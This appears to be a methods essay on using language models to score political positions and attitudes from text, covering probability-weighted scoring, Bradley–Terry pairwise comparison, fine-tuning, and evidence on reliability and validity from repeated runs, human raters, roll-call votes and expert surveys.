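Language models probably favour round numbers because these are more common in the text they learn from. Licht and colleagues report that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in one large training dataset, compared with about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". Newer models still favour round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined how Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B rate their own confidence from 0 to 100. Over 92% of the probability on their most likely answers fell on multiples of five, which make up about a fifth of the scale.

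The choice of scale can change the result. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini had to score answers on an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, and 58.5% of its scores were exactly 7.0. Converted to a 0–100 scale, 7.0 becomes 80. If the original scale had run from 6.5 to 7.5, a 7.0 would have become 50.

Political scores have a similar problem. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that between 44% and 67% of texts fell in the middle political category, depending on the scale. Many of those texts may well be moderate, but the difference between scales doesn't reflect a change in the writers' beliefs.

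Bunched scores are less of a problem for ranking large groups than for comparing individuals. Two people who both score 75 may differ quite a lot, and someone whose score rises from 75 to 85 may have changed only slightly.

### Weighting by probability

One remedy is to use all the probabilities the model assigned, instead of only its top answer. If P(k) is the probability that the next token is the number k, the weighted score on a 1–9 scale is

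s = Σ k × P(k) / Σ P(k)

where both sums run from 1 to 9. Dividing by the total is necessary because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't on the scale.

Suppose for one post the model gives probability 0.5 to "6", 0.3 to "7", 0.1 to "4" and 0.1 to words. The score is (3.0 + 2.1 + 0.4) / 0.9, or about 6.1. For another post it gives 0.5 to "6", 0.4 to "8" and 0.1 to words, so the score is (3.0 + 3.2) / 0.9, or about 6.9. Both posts would have scored 6 if we had used only the top answer.

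Licht and colleagues used a 1–9 scale because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens, which complicates the calculation. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) applies the same idea outside politics, to score how easy texts are to read.

Weighting helps only if the model spreads its probability over several numbers. Llama-3.3-70B put so much probability on its top answers that its scores were bunched almost as badly after weighting as before. Companies that sell access to closed models also reveal few or none of the probabilities. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, they could see probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and typically for more than 90% of texts, those tokens didn't include every number on the scale. They also avoided asking models to reason before answering, because earlier research had found that this can put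 nearly all the probability on a single answer.

### Comparing pairs

Pairwise comparison avoids asking for numbers. The model sees two texts and says which lies further along the scale, for example which author sounds more worried. After many such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model converts the answers into scores. If text i has score z_i and text j has score z_j, then

P(i beats j) = e^{z_i} / (e^{z_i} + e^{z_j})

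Suppose posts A, B and C have scores of 1.8, 0.7 and 0. e^1.8 is about 6, e^0.7 is about 2 and e^0 is 1, so A beats B with probability 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. B beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 6/7, or about 0.86.

We know the answers but not the scores, so a program searches for the scores that make those answers most probable. The answers don't have to be consistent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the program places the three closer together.

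Only differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities the same. The method can therefore rank ten posts by how worried they sound, but it can't establish whether any of them sounds worried in absolute terms. Even if all ten writers are terrified, one post will still get the lowest score. To set an absolute level, a researcher has to include some texts whose positions on the scale are already known.

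The order of the texts also affects the answers. Licht and colleagues presented each pair in four ways, swapping which text came first and which had the label "1". In one example, the model's probability of choosing a particular text in the pair was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 across the four layouts. They used the average, 0.688.

Another drawback is the number of comparisons, since a thousand posts make 499,500 possible pairs. A small sample of them is usually enough. One of the datasets Licht and colleagues used has 935 texts and only 9,489 pairs, so each text appears in about 20 pairs.

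### Fine-tuning on labelled pairs

If people have already compared some of the texts, a researcher can fine-tune a smaller model, which means training it further on those comparisons. The model reads a text x and produces a score r(x). For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(x_h) − r(x_l))

where x_h is the text people placed higher, x_l is the other one, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^{−d}). This is Bradley–Terry again, since σ(z_i − z_j) is the probability that i beats j. If the model scores the higher text at 2 and the lower one at 1, the loss is 0.31. If it gets them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Once trained, the model can score a new text by itself, without any comparisons.

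Researchers can also fine-tune a model on labels for single sentences. In *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, Golub and Padó (2026) trained small models to label manifesto sentences as left, right or other, using over a million sentences that experts had labelled. A manifesto's score is the number of right sentences minus the number of left ones, divided by the total number of sentences. Irrelevant sentences therefore pull the score towards zero, which they don't do in Le Mens and Gallego's method.

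On newer manifestos, the best fine-tuned model ranked parties much as the experts' labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The language model Olmo 3 7B, working from instructions alone, reached 0.67. This isn't strong evidence against prompting, because Olmo is small, Golub and Padó tried only one simple setup, and the fine-tuned models had learned from the same coding scheme that the researchers used to grade them.

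### Comparing the methods

Licht and colleagues compared these approaches on three datasets in which people had judged pairs of texts. One contains 334 survey answers about immigration, which people compared for fear or worry. They were told to ignore whether the writer disliked or blamed immigrants. Another contains 935 advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections, compared for negativity. The third contains 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, compared for grandstanding, as opposed to asking for or giving information.

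They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the human judgements to get reference scores, then checked how well each method ranked 100 texts from each dataset. The prompted models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table shows rank correlations with the reference scores for the largest Qwen model, given five examples in its prompt, and for DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned.

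| Method | Immigration fear | Ad negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prompting (Qwen 72B) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Weighted pointwise prompting (Qwen 72B) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa, 1,000 training pairs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 training pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, all training pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Among the prompting methods, Licht and colleagues rank weighted pointwise scoring first, pairwise comparison second and plain pointwise scoring last. This is a little surprising, because people usually judge texts more reliably by comparing two than by rating one. Examples in the prompt also help. The smallest Qwen model's correlation on immigration fear rose from 0.63 without examples to 0.81 with five.

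Weighted scores were better than pairwise comparison at ordering the texts but worse at showing how far apart they were. Licht and colleagues measured the typical size of the errors after putting all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For the largest Qwen model, the error on grandstanding was 0.29 with weighted scores and 0.19 with pairwise comparison. On immigration fear, it was 0.20 and 0.16. This test may favour pairwise comparison somewhat, since the reference scores also come from a Bradley–Terry model.

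The abstract reports that fine-tuning with as few as 1,000 pairs "can match or exceed" prompting. With 1,000 pairs, DeBERTa beat the best prompted model only on grandstanding. A fine-tuned Llama 8B roughly tied with the best prompted model on immigration fear (0.86 against 0.87), and no fine-tuned model quite matched prompting on the advertisements. A thousand pairs is still not many, and the resulting model takes little compute to run, so fine-tuning seems like a good choice for anyone who can get the labels.

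The human judgements aren't perfect either. Licht and colleagues had four people judge 60 pairs of survey answers on which the human-based scores and the model's scores strongly disagreed. The judges didn't know which method had produced which order. By majority vote, they sided with the model on 41 pairs and with the human-based scores on one. Two of the judges had co-written the paper, but the result suggests that some of the models' apparent errors were errors in the human-based scores.

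These models are old, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. More importantly, all three datasets measure how a text comes across to readers. A method could score perfectly on them and still be a poor guide to whether the person who wrote a fearful survey answer was actually afraid.

### What replaces the statistical model

A researcher using a language model names the dimension in the prompt, rather than interpreting it afterwards as with Wordfish. The model can also detect how strongly a text expresses a position. Benoit and colleagues compare a line from *Das Kapital* that likens capital to a vampire living off labour with a Liberal Democrat promise to set up a review of the living wage. Both are pro-worker, but the first is clearly far more radical, and word counts would probably miss the difference.

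The prompt only partly defines the dimension. Le Mens and Gallego didn't explain what "left" and "right" meant, so the model relied on what it had learned in training. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* presents this as a strength, because words like "ideology" are hard to define and the models' training data includes them in many contexts. But the researcher can't state exactly what the score measures, and another model may have learned a slightly different meaning.

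Defining the scale explicitly helps, but every definition contains assumptions. Benoit and colleagues' scale for taxes and spending runs from high spending with high taxes to low spending with low taxes, so a party that promises more spending and lower taxes doesn't fit on it.

Scores from older scaling methods also depend on how left and right are defined. In *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, Parschan (2026) ran 17 scaling methods on the same texts. One of the older methods defines left and right with lists of keywords, and changing the keywords moved the German party AfD from the far right to the far left. Changing the prompt in Le Mens and Gallego's method had little effect, although Parschan's main measure detects only changes that shift all the parties in the same direction.

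Training also teaches a model about particular authors. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), GPT-6 Luna compared pairs of European parties without reading anything they had written, and the resulting Bradley–Terry scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' placements. A model that recognises the author of a text could therefore give a plausible score while largely ignoring the text. Corti and Siraj told their models not to infer positions from party names, but they put the party's name at the top of every batch of sentences.

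A researcher who scores texts with a language model also loses an explicit account of how an author's position produces words. Wordfish's equation for this is wrong in known ways, but researchers can test its assumptions and use it to estimate uncertainty. A language model's token probabilities are a poor substitute for those estimates. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, that is the chance that it will print a 6, which may differ from the chance that 6 is correct. Bradley–Terry is a proper statistical model, but it describes how the language model answers comparisons and leaves out how the author's views led to the text.

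This makes errors harder to trace than with Wordfish, where Lauderdale and Herzog could find the words that led it to misplace Kent Conrad. Corti and Siraj asked their models to quote the phrase behind each score, which lets a reader check whether the score is reasonable. But the model also generated the quotation, and the quoted phrase may not be what led to the score.

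## Evidence from repeated scoring

Suppose a model reads ten of someone's posts and scores their worry about AI at 8. Whether a second attempt also gives 8 depends on what changes between attempts. A researcher could run the same prompt again, run it after the model is updated, reword it, switch to another company's model, or score ten other posts by the same person. High reliability in one of these tests is only weak evidence of high reliability in the others.

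### Running the same prompt again

Even at a temperature of zero, a model can answer the same prompt differently. The chips that run it do many calculations in parallel, and tiny numerical differences between runs can tip a borderline case. To measure how much answers vary, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 label up to 500 texts 30 times with the same prompt, for each of 12 tasks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

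α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives about 0. Researchers often treat 0.8 as good.

On most tasks, agreement between runs quickly settled at a high level. It was lowest when the model predicted whether someone voted for Biden or Trump from a short profile that left out their party and ideology. The model had little information, so small differences between runs could easily change its answer.

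GPT-3.5 is old, but newer models are also consistent. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report three runs of Gemma 4 on political advertisements. Its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. These scores are almost identical, but they are low. They also don't show whether the model got the same advertisements wrong each time, since two runs can make the same number of mistakes on different texts.

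### Waiting three months

Benoit and colleagues scored their 235 manifestos in August and September 2024 and again in December. They also repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, three open-weight models that anyone can download and keep. The table shows how the averages correlated.

| Issue | Original models, three months apart | Original models against open-weight models |
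|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Social policy | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Immigration | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| European Union | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Environment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Decentralisation | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Benoit and colleagues later described the three-month correlation as "above 0.95", which is true of four of the six issues. The second run used newer versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o and the same version of Gemini, so it was a harder test than rerunning identical models. The correlations are between averages of up to 18 scores, so anyone who asks one model once should expect less agreement.

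Reliability was low for decentralisation mainly because nearly every manifesto favours it. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the parties, so it falls when those differences are small, even if the model is just as precise. Suppose a model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the parties' true positions have a standard deviation of 2, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 0.16), or 0.96. If their positions have a standard deviation of only 0.6, it is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. Reliability would also be lower in a group of people who all worry about AI to a similar degree.

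A high correlation can also hide a shift in every score. If an updated model scored every text one point higher, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the old ones. This doesn't matter for ranking parties, but someone tracking one author over time could mistake the effect of the update for a change in the author's beliefs. Rescoring the old posts with the new model avoids this.

### Closed models that change or disappear

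Researchers often cannot go back to the old model, because a company that runs a closed model can update or retire it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI's model names ending in "latest" refer to versions that change without notice. They also describe work by Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling, who gave models the same labelling tasks over several months. The models' answers varied enough to affect whether later statistical results were significant. They also varied more than the answers of a pool of crowd workers, except for those from a copy of Llama that the researchers had installed themselves, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that comparing several different models with a single pool of people makes the people look more consistent.

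*Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) points out that chat apps can tailor their answers to the user, especially with memory switched on. Two people who paste in the same ten posts might therefore get different scores.

The obvious solution is to save a copy of an open-weight model. For researchers who prefer a closed model, *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) proposes labeling the texts with an open-weight model too and checking whether the two models' labels are statistically distinguishable. If they aren't, other researchers can still use the open-weight model to approximately reproduce the labels after the closed model is gone. The right-hand column of the table suggests this would work for most issues in party manifestos.

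### Rewording the prompt

Benoit and colleagues tried nine versions of their scoring prompt on 16 manifestos. They combined three descriptions of the model, such as "You are highly intelligent", with three kinds of encouragement, such as "This will be fun!" Of the 2,592 scores, 157 (6%) differed from the score that most versions gave, nearly always by one point out of seven.

This is reassuring but not a very demanding test, since every version kept the same definitions of the issue and of the seven points. Their summarising prompt was more sensitive. When it covered all six issues at once, the results depended somewhat on the order of the issues, and the last summary was sometimes cut short, so they switched to a separate prompt for each issue.

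Barrie and colleagues used a separate program to paraphrase the instructions. In a stance inference task, where GPT-3.5 had to decide whether tweets were for or against Trump, alpha fell below 0.8 even with fairly mild paraphrases. Some of the instability in other tasks came from responses in the wrong format. When the model sorted survey answers by the most important issue they named, agreement rose sharply once Barrie and colleagues removed those responses.

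Current models are probably less sensitive to prompt wording, but it still seems to affect tasks that require interpretation. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) found that labels varied substantially between equivalent prompts on an interpretative task, and less on one that relied on factual knowledge. Taking a majority vote across several prompts made the labels more reproducible. For numerical scores, the equivalent would be to average over several wordings.

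Researchers also vary prompts deliberately, hoping for better answers. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested two popular techniques, giving the model a persona and asking it to reason step by step, on four political science tasks. They tried each technique on six open-weight models of various sizes, using prompts with and without labelled examples. Both techniques sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. No model was best on every task, and medium-sized models often matched or beat larger ones from the same family.

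McLaren and colleagues' main finding is that the effect of each choice, such as the model or the prompt, depended heavily on the others, so a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. Careful researchers could therefore get different results from different but reasonable choices, and less careful ones could try many combinations and report the one that supports their hypothesis. McLaren and colleagues recommend keeping the instructions fixed, comparing setups against a sample of texts that people have labelled, and setting aside a separate sample for the final test if the prompt changes during this process.

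### Changing the model

Benoit and colleagues had every model score every model's summaries. The models' scores for the same summaries mostly agreed, but their summaries of the same manifesto differed more. On decentralisation, the average scores given by different models correlated at about 0.86, because all three were scoring the same summaries. When the scores were grouped by which model had written the summary, the correlations were only 0.50 to 0.69.

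Agreement is often much lower when models label single short texts. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) relabelled the data from 14 published studies with 15 models. According to a reader's notes on the paper, alpha between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. These figures aren't directly comparable with correlations between whole-manifesto averages, and alpha can be low when one label is rare, even if the models agree on most texts. Still, the gap is large, and ten posts by one person are more like the short texts than a manifesto.

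Disagreement between models can change a study's conclusions. In three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera changed only which model labelled the texts and kept the statistical analysis the same. They report that changing the model could reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

Not all disagreement comes from faults in the models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models label texts from 14 studies, and then the three researchers independently labelled the same texts. They measured disagreement among the models as the chance that two randomly drawn answers would differ. In the studies where the human coders were more reliable, that chance was 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. Most models were also more sensitive to prompt changes on the texts that divided people.

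This suggests unclear questions cause some of the instability. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one study's vague instructions, alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with those people. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated. For the ten posts, specifying what "worried" means might therefore help more than switching models.

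### Scoring other texts by the same author

All the tests so far rescore the same texts. This makes sense for manifestos, because a manifesto is a party's complete official statement. But ten of a person's posts are only a sample of what they write, and another ten might give a different score. This variation between samples is often the largest source of random error in scores for individuals.

Suppose each author has a long-run average score, and their individual posts vary around it. Let σ_b² be the variance between authors' long-run averages and σ_w² the variance between posts by the same author. Averaging n independent posts divides the second variance by n, so

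reliability = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/n)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula written in terms of variances. Suppose that, on a 10-point scale, authors' averages have a standard deviation of 1 and each author's posts have a standard deviation of 2. Then σ_b² is 1 and σ_w² is 4:

| Posts scored | Reliability | 95% margin of error for one author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | ±3.9 |
| 10 | 0.71 | ±1.2 |
| 100 | 0.96 | ±0.4 |

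When a score is based on ten posts, its margin of error is larger than the typical difference between authors. If an author scores 6 in January and 8 in March, each from ten posts, the margin of error for the change is about ±1.75, so the rise is only just distinguishable from chance.

Now suppose the model's answers for a single post vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten posts scored once each, the error variance of the average is (4 + 0.09) / 10, or 0.409. Scoring every post 100 times would reduce it only to 0.400, while scoring ten more posts once each would reduce it to about 0.205 with about a hundredth as many extra runs.

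The formula assumes that the posts are independent, but people often post several times about the same news story, in the same mood. If the ten posts' deviations from the author's average correlate at 0.3 with one another, the reliability falls from 0.71 to 0.40. Spreading the sample over several months should help. The way posts are selected can also bias the score. For example, a sample found by searching for "AI risk" will probably overstate how worried the author usually sounds, and a larger sample from the same search won't correct that.

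A researcher can estimate this reliability by randomly splitting each author's posts into two halves, scoring each half, and correlating the two scores across authors. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the full set. This needs no extra model runs if the posts already have individual scores. If an author wrote only ten posts about AI, scoring all ten describes those posts without sampling error, but they are still a small sample of what the author might have written.

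### Errors that repeat

None of these tests can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2024), Törnberg had GPT-4 identify politicians' parties from single tweets. In the US, its accuracy was 0.934 and its inter-coder reliability was 0.982. If the two parties were equally common, a reliability of 0.982 means two sets of answers differed on about 1% of tweets. But 6.6% of the answers were wrong, so the model must have repeated most of its mistakes.

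Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took the five best combinations of model and prompt for labelling tweets as civil or uncivil. For each pair of combinations, they divided the number of tweets that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The average was 0.52, whereas unrelated errors would have given 0.13. In a second dataset, about threats, the average was 0.63, compared with 0.12 for unrelated errors.

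One explanation is that some tweets are ambiguous, as Nakamura and colleagues' results would suggest. Another is that the models learned from much the same text and so make the same mistakes. All five combinations mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about 10% of the total. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had fine-tuned on human labels, got 182 of those right, so most of them weren't too ambiguous to label, though RoBERTa may just have learned these coders' habits. Even if the coders were right, adding RoBERTa to a majority vote wouldn't have helped on these tweets, because the other five would have outvoted it.

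## Evidence from experts, human coders and votes

A model can give the same score every time and still be wrong, so researchers also compare its scores with measurements made in other ways. They have mostly done this with politicians and parties, because many already have scores based on expert judgments, voting records or ratings by crowds of paid readers. These comparisons are the best evidence that language models can measure political positions from text.

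### Agreement with people who read the same text

Le Mens and Gallego tested their method on four kinds of text:

| Texts | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| 899 tweets by members of the US Congress | Average rating by members of the public |
| 98 US senators, 100 tweets each | Roll-call votes |
| 18 British party manifestos | Political scientists' coding of each sentence |
| 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages | Crowd workers' coding of translations |

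Le Mens and Gallego report that the best models' correlations with benchmarks from experts, crowds and votes exceeded 0.90.

GPT-4 couldn't have memorised the 899 tweets, because members of Congress posted them after its training data ended in September 2021. They are therefore the best test of whether it can place a text by reading it. Le Mens and Gallego recruited 597 US residents to place the tweets between left and right without knowing who had written them. About 20 people saw each tweet, and GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.90 with their average ratings.

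Individual readers agreed with one another much less. Two randomly chosen people's ratings correlated at 0.54. GPT-4's ratings correlated with one person's at 0.68, about as well as the average of five other people's ratings did.

However, GPT-4 answered NA for 285 of the tweets, so the 0.90 applies only to the other 614. The human raters also found the excluded tweets less political. On average, about 11 raters gave a position to each excluded tweet, compared with about 18 for each tweet that GPT-4 scored. Skipping these tweets is reasonable, but the tweets that remain are the easiest to place.

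On the British manifestos, the best models agreed with the political scientists about as closely as crowd workers did. An older approach using GPT-3 had already come fairly close. *How to train your stochastic parrot* (Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott, 2025) used the model to estimate the probability that each sentence was conservative or liberal, and the resulting scores correlated with the expert coding at 0.92 and 0.80 on the two policy dimensions.

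The models and the political scientists may agree on manifestos partly because both worked sentence by sentence. Agreement on social policy fell when the models read whole manifestos instead. Le Mens and Gallego suggest this explanation in *Scaling Political Texts with Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. Campbell and Fiske warned that measures can agree because they share a method.

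The speeches come from a debate about ending state support for uncompetitive coal mines. The models read each speech in its original language, while the crowd workers read official translations into six languages. In the earlier version of the paper, the best models' scores correlated with the crowd average at 0.89 or higher, similar to the agreement between crowds who read different translations. Wordfish could score these speeches only after translation, because it needs texts that share a vocabulary.

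### Telling members of the same party apart

The Senate's two-party split can give a high correlation even to a method that ranks each party's members backwards. Suppose six senators have the following positions according to their votes, and two methods try to recover them:

| Senator | Votes | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat 1 | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| Democrat 2 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Democrat 3 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
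| Republican 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Republican 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Republican 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Method A detects only party and gives everyone in a party the same score, but its scores correlate with the votes at 0.98 overall. Method B's scores still correlate at 0.92 overall, even though they put the members of each party in exactly the reverse order, a correlation of −1 within each party.

This makes the within-party correlations the harder test. The supplement by Le Mens and Gallego gives them for the 899 tweets:

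| Method | Tweets scored | All tweets | Democratic tweets | Republican tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 614 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 557 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 891 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 840 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| BERT classifier | 899 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 899 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Word-embedding classifier | 899 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

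GPT-3.5 shows how misleading the overall figure can be. Its 0.76 looks respectable, but it could barely put Democratic tweets in order.

The three classifiers at the bottom use older methods. Le Mens and Gallego trained them on about a million congressional tweets to predict the author's party. The first, BERT, is a small language model from 2018, the second uses word frequencies, and the third represents each word as a list of numbers. A tweet's position is how typical it looks of Republicans minus how typical it looks of Democrats.

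GPT-4 beat all three, but it also skipped the less political tweets. Llama 3 8B is a fairer comparison because it scored nearly all of them. Overall it did about as well as BERT, but it did much better on Democratic tweets (0.63 against 0.44) and slightly better on Republican ones. The language models' main advantage therefore seems to be in detecting differences within a party. The test still favours them somewhat, because they were given the same question as the human raters, whereas the classifiers were trained only to tell the parties apart.

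GPT-4's correlation drops from 0.90 to about 0.69 within parties partly because tweets from one party differ less, which lowers the correlation even if GPT-4 reads them just as accurately. The same happened with manifestos on decentralisation. The human averages are also less reliable within parties (0.80 for Democratic tweets and 0.87 for Republican ones), but correcting for this raises GPT-4's correlations only to about 0.77 and 0.73. GPT-4 therefore detects a good part of the differences that readers see within a party, but far from all.

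Le Mens and Gallego also asked the models how typical each tweet was of each party and took the difference, as with the classifiers. These scores matched the human left-right ratings about as well as the direct scores did, and slightly better within parties. This is a problem for discriminant validity because it suggests that a "left-right" score for a congressional tweet is hard to distinguish from a partisanship score.

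The within-party test on the manifestos checks whether a model can track changes in one party's position between elections. Le Mens and Gallego report close agreement with the experts on this test too, but each party had only six manifestos. With six texts, even an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98.

### Agreement with votes

The senators' votes provide a different kind of test because they are behaviour outside the text. If a model makes the same mistakes as human readers, those mistakes raise its agreement with the readers but not with the votes.

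Le Mens and Gallego compared senators' average scores in the Congress of 2021–23 with a version of NOMINATE estimated separately for each Congress, leaving out two senators who had tweeted too little. The scores agreed closely with these vote-based estimates, both overall and within each party. They also did better than the classifiers, particularly within parties, even though the classifiers had been trained on roughly a quarter of a million tweets by senators. The scores also agreed closely overall with a measure based on campaign donations, but less closely within parties.

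The overall correlation doesn't show that language models are better than counting words. In Vafa and colleagues' study, Wordfish, which counts words, had already reached a correlation of 0.87 on senators' tweets. Neither Le Mens and Gallego nor Benoit and colleagues ran Wordfish on their own texts, so the methods can be compared only loosely, across studies that used different senators and amounts of text. A clearer advantage of language models is that they can score one new author immediately, whereas Wordfish needs many authors' texts to find a dimension.

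One weakness of the senator test is that the models may recognise a senator, perhaps from a tweet about a home state or a bill, and rely on what they already know about that person. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, had models compare US federal agencies by name alone, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a survey of federal executives. The test on separate tweets is less exposed to this problem because its benchmark is how the text reads, not what the author is known for.

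### Agreement with expert surveys

Benoit and colleagues compared their scores for 235 manifestos with surveys in which political scientists placed the same parties. These experts drew on everything they knew about a party, including how it behaved in office, and the surveys didn't refer them to the manifestos. This makes the comparison more demanding than one between two readers of the same text.

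To estimate how much agreement was possible, Benoit and colleagues randomly split the experts in one survey into two groups 1,000 times and correlated the groups' average placements. The last column of the table applies the ceiling formula from earlier, with the agreement between the two groups as the survey's reliability and the models' agreement with themselves three months apart as the models' reliability.

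| Issue | Models and experts | Two groups of experts | Ceiling for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Social policy | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

A model's agreement with experts can exceed the agreement between the two groups of experts, which Benoit and colleagues treat as an upper bound. Both groups' averages contain random error, so a measure with less of it can agree with one group better than the other group does. This probably explains how the models slightly exceeded the bound on social policy and immigration. The upper bounds in the last column are also approximate, because the split groups came from one survey and most of the comparisons used another.

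On the first five issues, the models came within 0.06 of the ceiling, so random error can account for most of their disagreement with the experts. Random error can't account for most of the disagreement on decentralisation, where the experts spread parties across the whole scale although the manifestos hardly differ.

The models' knowledge of party types could inflate these correlations, much as party membership does in the Senate. Knowing only whether a party is green, socialist or nationalist would probably be enough to score it quite well on immigration. Benoit and colleagues argue that if the models were recalling what they had learned about each party, they should have matched the experts on decentralisation too. They also had GPT-4o rescore the summaries with party names removed, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. This is reassuring, but over half the summaries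 had never contained a name, and the models that wrote the summaries had seen the full manifestos.

The models also agreed with the experts more closely than a scale based on the Manifesto Project's human coding did. The project's trained coders assign every sentence of a manifesto to a category, and researchers build scales from the counts. On taxes and spending, one such scale correlated with the experts at about 0.55, compared with 0.87 for the models. Some of that gap arises because the categories don't match the issue well. The scale counted sentences for and against expanding welfare and education, and a party can support expanding both without mentioning taxes.

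Benoit and colleagues then checked the scores against a prediction of most theories of coalition government, that a coalition's agreed policy should lie between the positions of its member parties. For the published agreements of 23 coalitions, 64% of the models' scores fell inside that range, compared with 38% of the scores from hand coding.

If every score were random, a two-party coalition's score would fall within the range of its members' scores one time in three, and a three-party coalition's one time in two. On average, a little under half of these 23 coalitions would fall within that range by chance. The models did somewhat better than chance, and the hand-coded scores did no better.

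### Where there is nothing to check against

These tests come from places that political scientists have studied closely. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) instead studies the Middle East and North Africa, where many important parties never publish a manifesto and expert surveys barely exist. Gara treats each language model as one fallible expert on a panel and records where the panel disagrees.

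Nine models from eight laboratories placed parties on scales from −10 to +10 and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.86. Gara states that this shows reliability, not validity. In a small pilot, one model rescored the same parties from cited documents, and its scores changed more than they did when Gara switched to a different model. This suggests that agreement among the models was a poor guide to how well their scores would hold up against the documents.

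Some of the disagreement was informative too. The models gave sharply different scores for whether certain parties supported their country's founding order. They agreed on the facts, but some scored a party's support for the order it had overthrown and others its support for the order it was now defending. Averaging the scores would have put such a party near the middle, which neither interpretation supports.

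### What agreement can validate

The people who rated the 899 tweets judged each tweet's political position without knowing anything about its author. GPT-4's agreement with them is evidence that it reads political tweets much as American readers do. The agreement would be just as high if an aide had written every tweet and the politician believed none of it. Readers can therefore validate a score for a text's position, and often for the stance its author expresses, but they have no special way of knowing what the author believes.

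Votes have consequences, and they provide evidence about the person as well as the text. A senator who tweets like a radical but votes like a moderate will lower the correlation between tweet scores and vote scores. But votes are also public, and the same party leaders, donors and constituents watch both votes and tweets. A senator who privately disagrees with the party but tweets and votes with it will get matching scores, so the agreement validates the tweet score only as a measure of the senator's public position.

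Experts may sometimes recognize that a party's position differs from what it says, but they too mostly observe its public conduct. Benoit and colleagues say that the true positions they would like to know "exist only in the minds of politicians". They settle for stated preferences and leave it to theories of politics to explain how these relate to true positions.

### From politicians to ordinary writers

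Politicians are unusually easy to score because their job is to take positions in public, and most of them want voters to understand those positions. Even so, GPT-4 found nothing to score in about a third of the congressional tweets, so 100 tweets from a politician yield about 68 usable scores. Ten posts by someone who mostly writes about football might not yield any usable scores.

Politicians' views on different issues also tend to go together. If we know a senator's party and view on taxes, we can usually guess their view on gun control. This works much less well for the public. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan found that a single dimension describes the public's opinions poorly. A language model that infers unstated views from this pattern will often be right about senators but will make more mistakes about their constituents.

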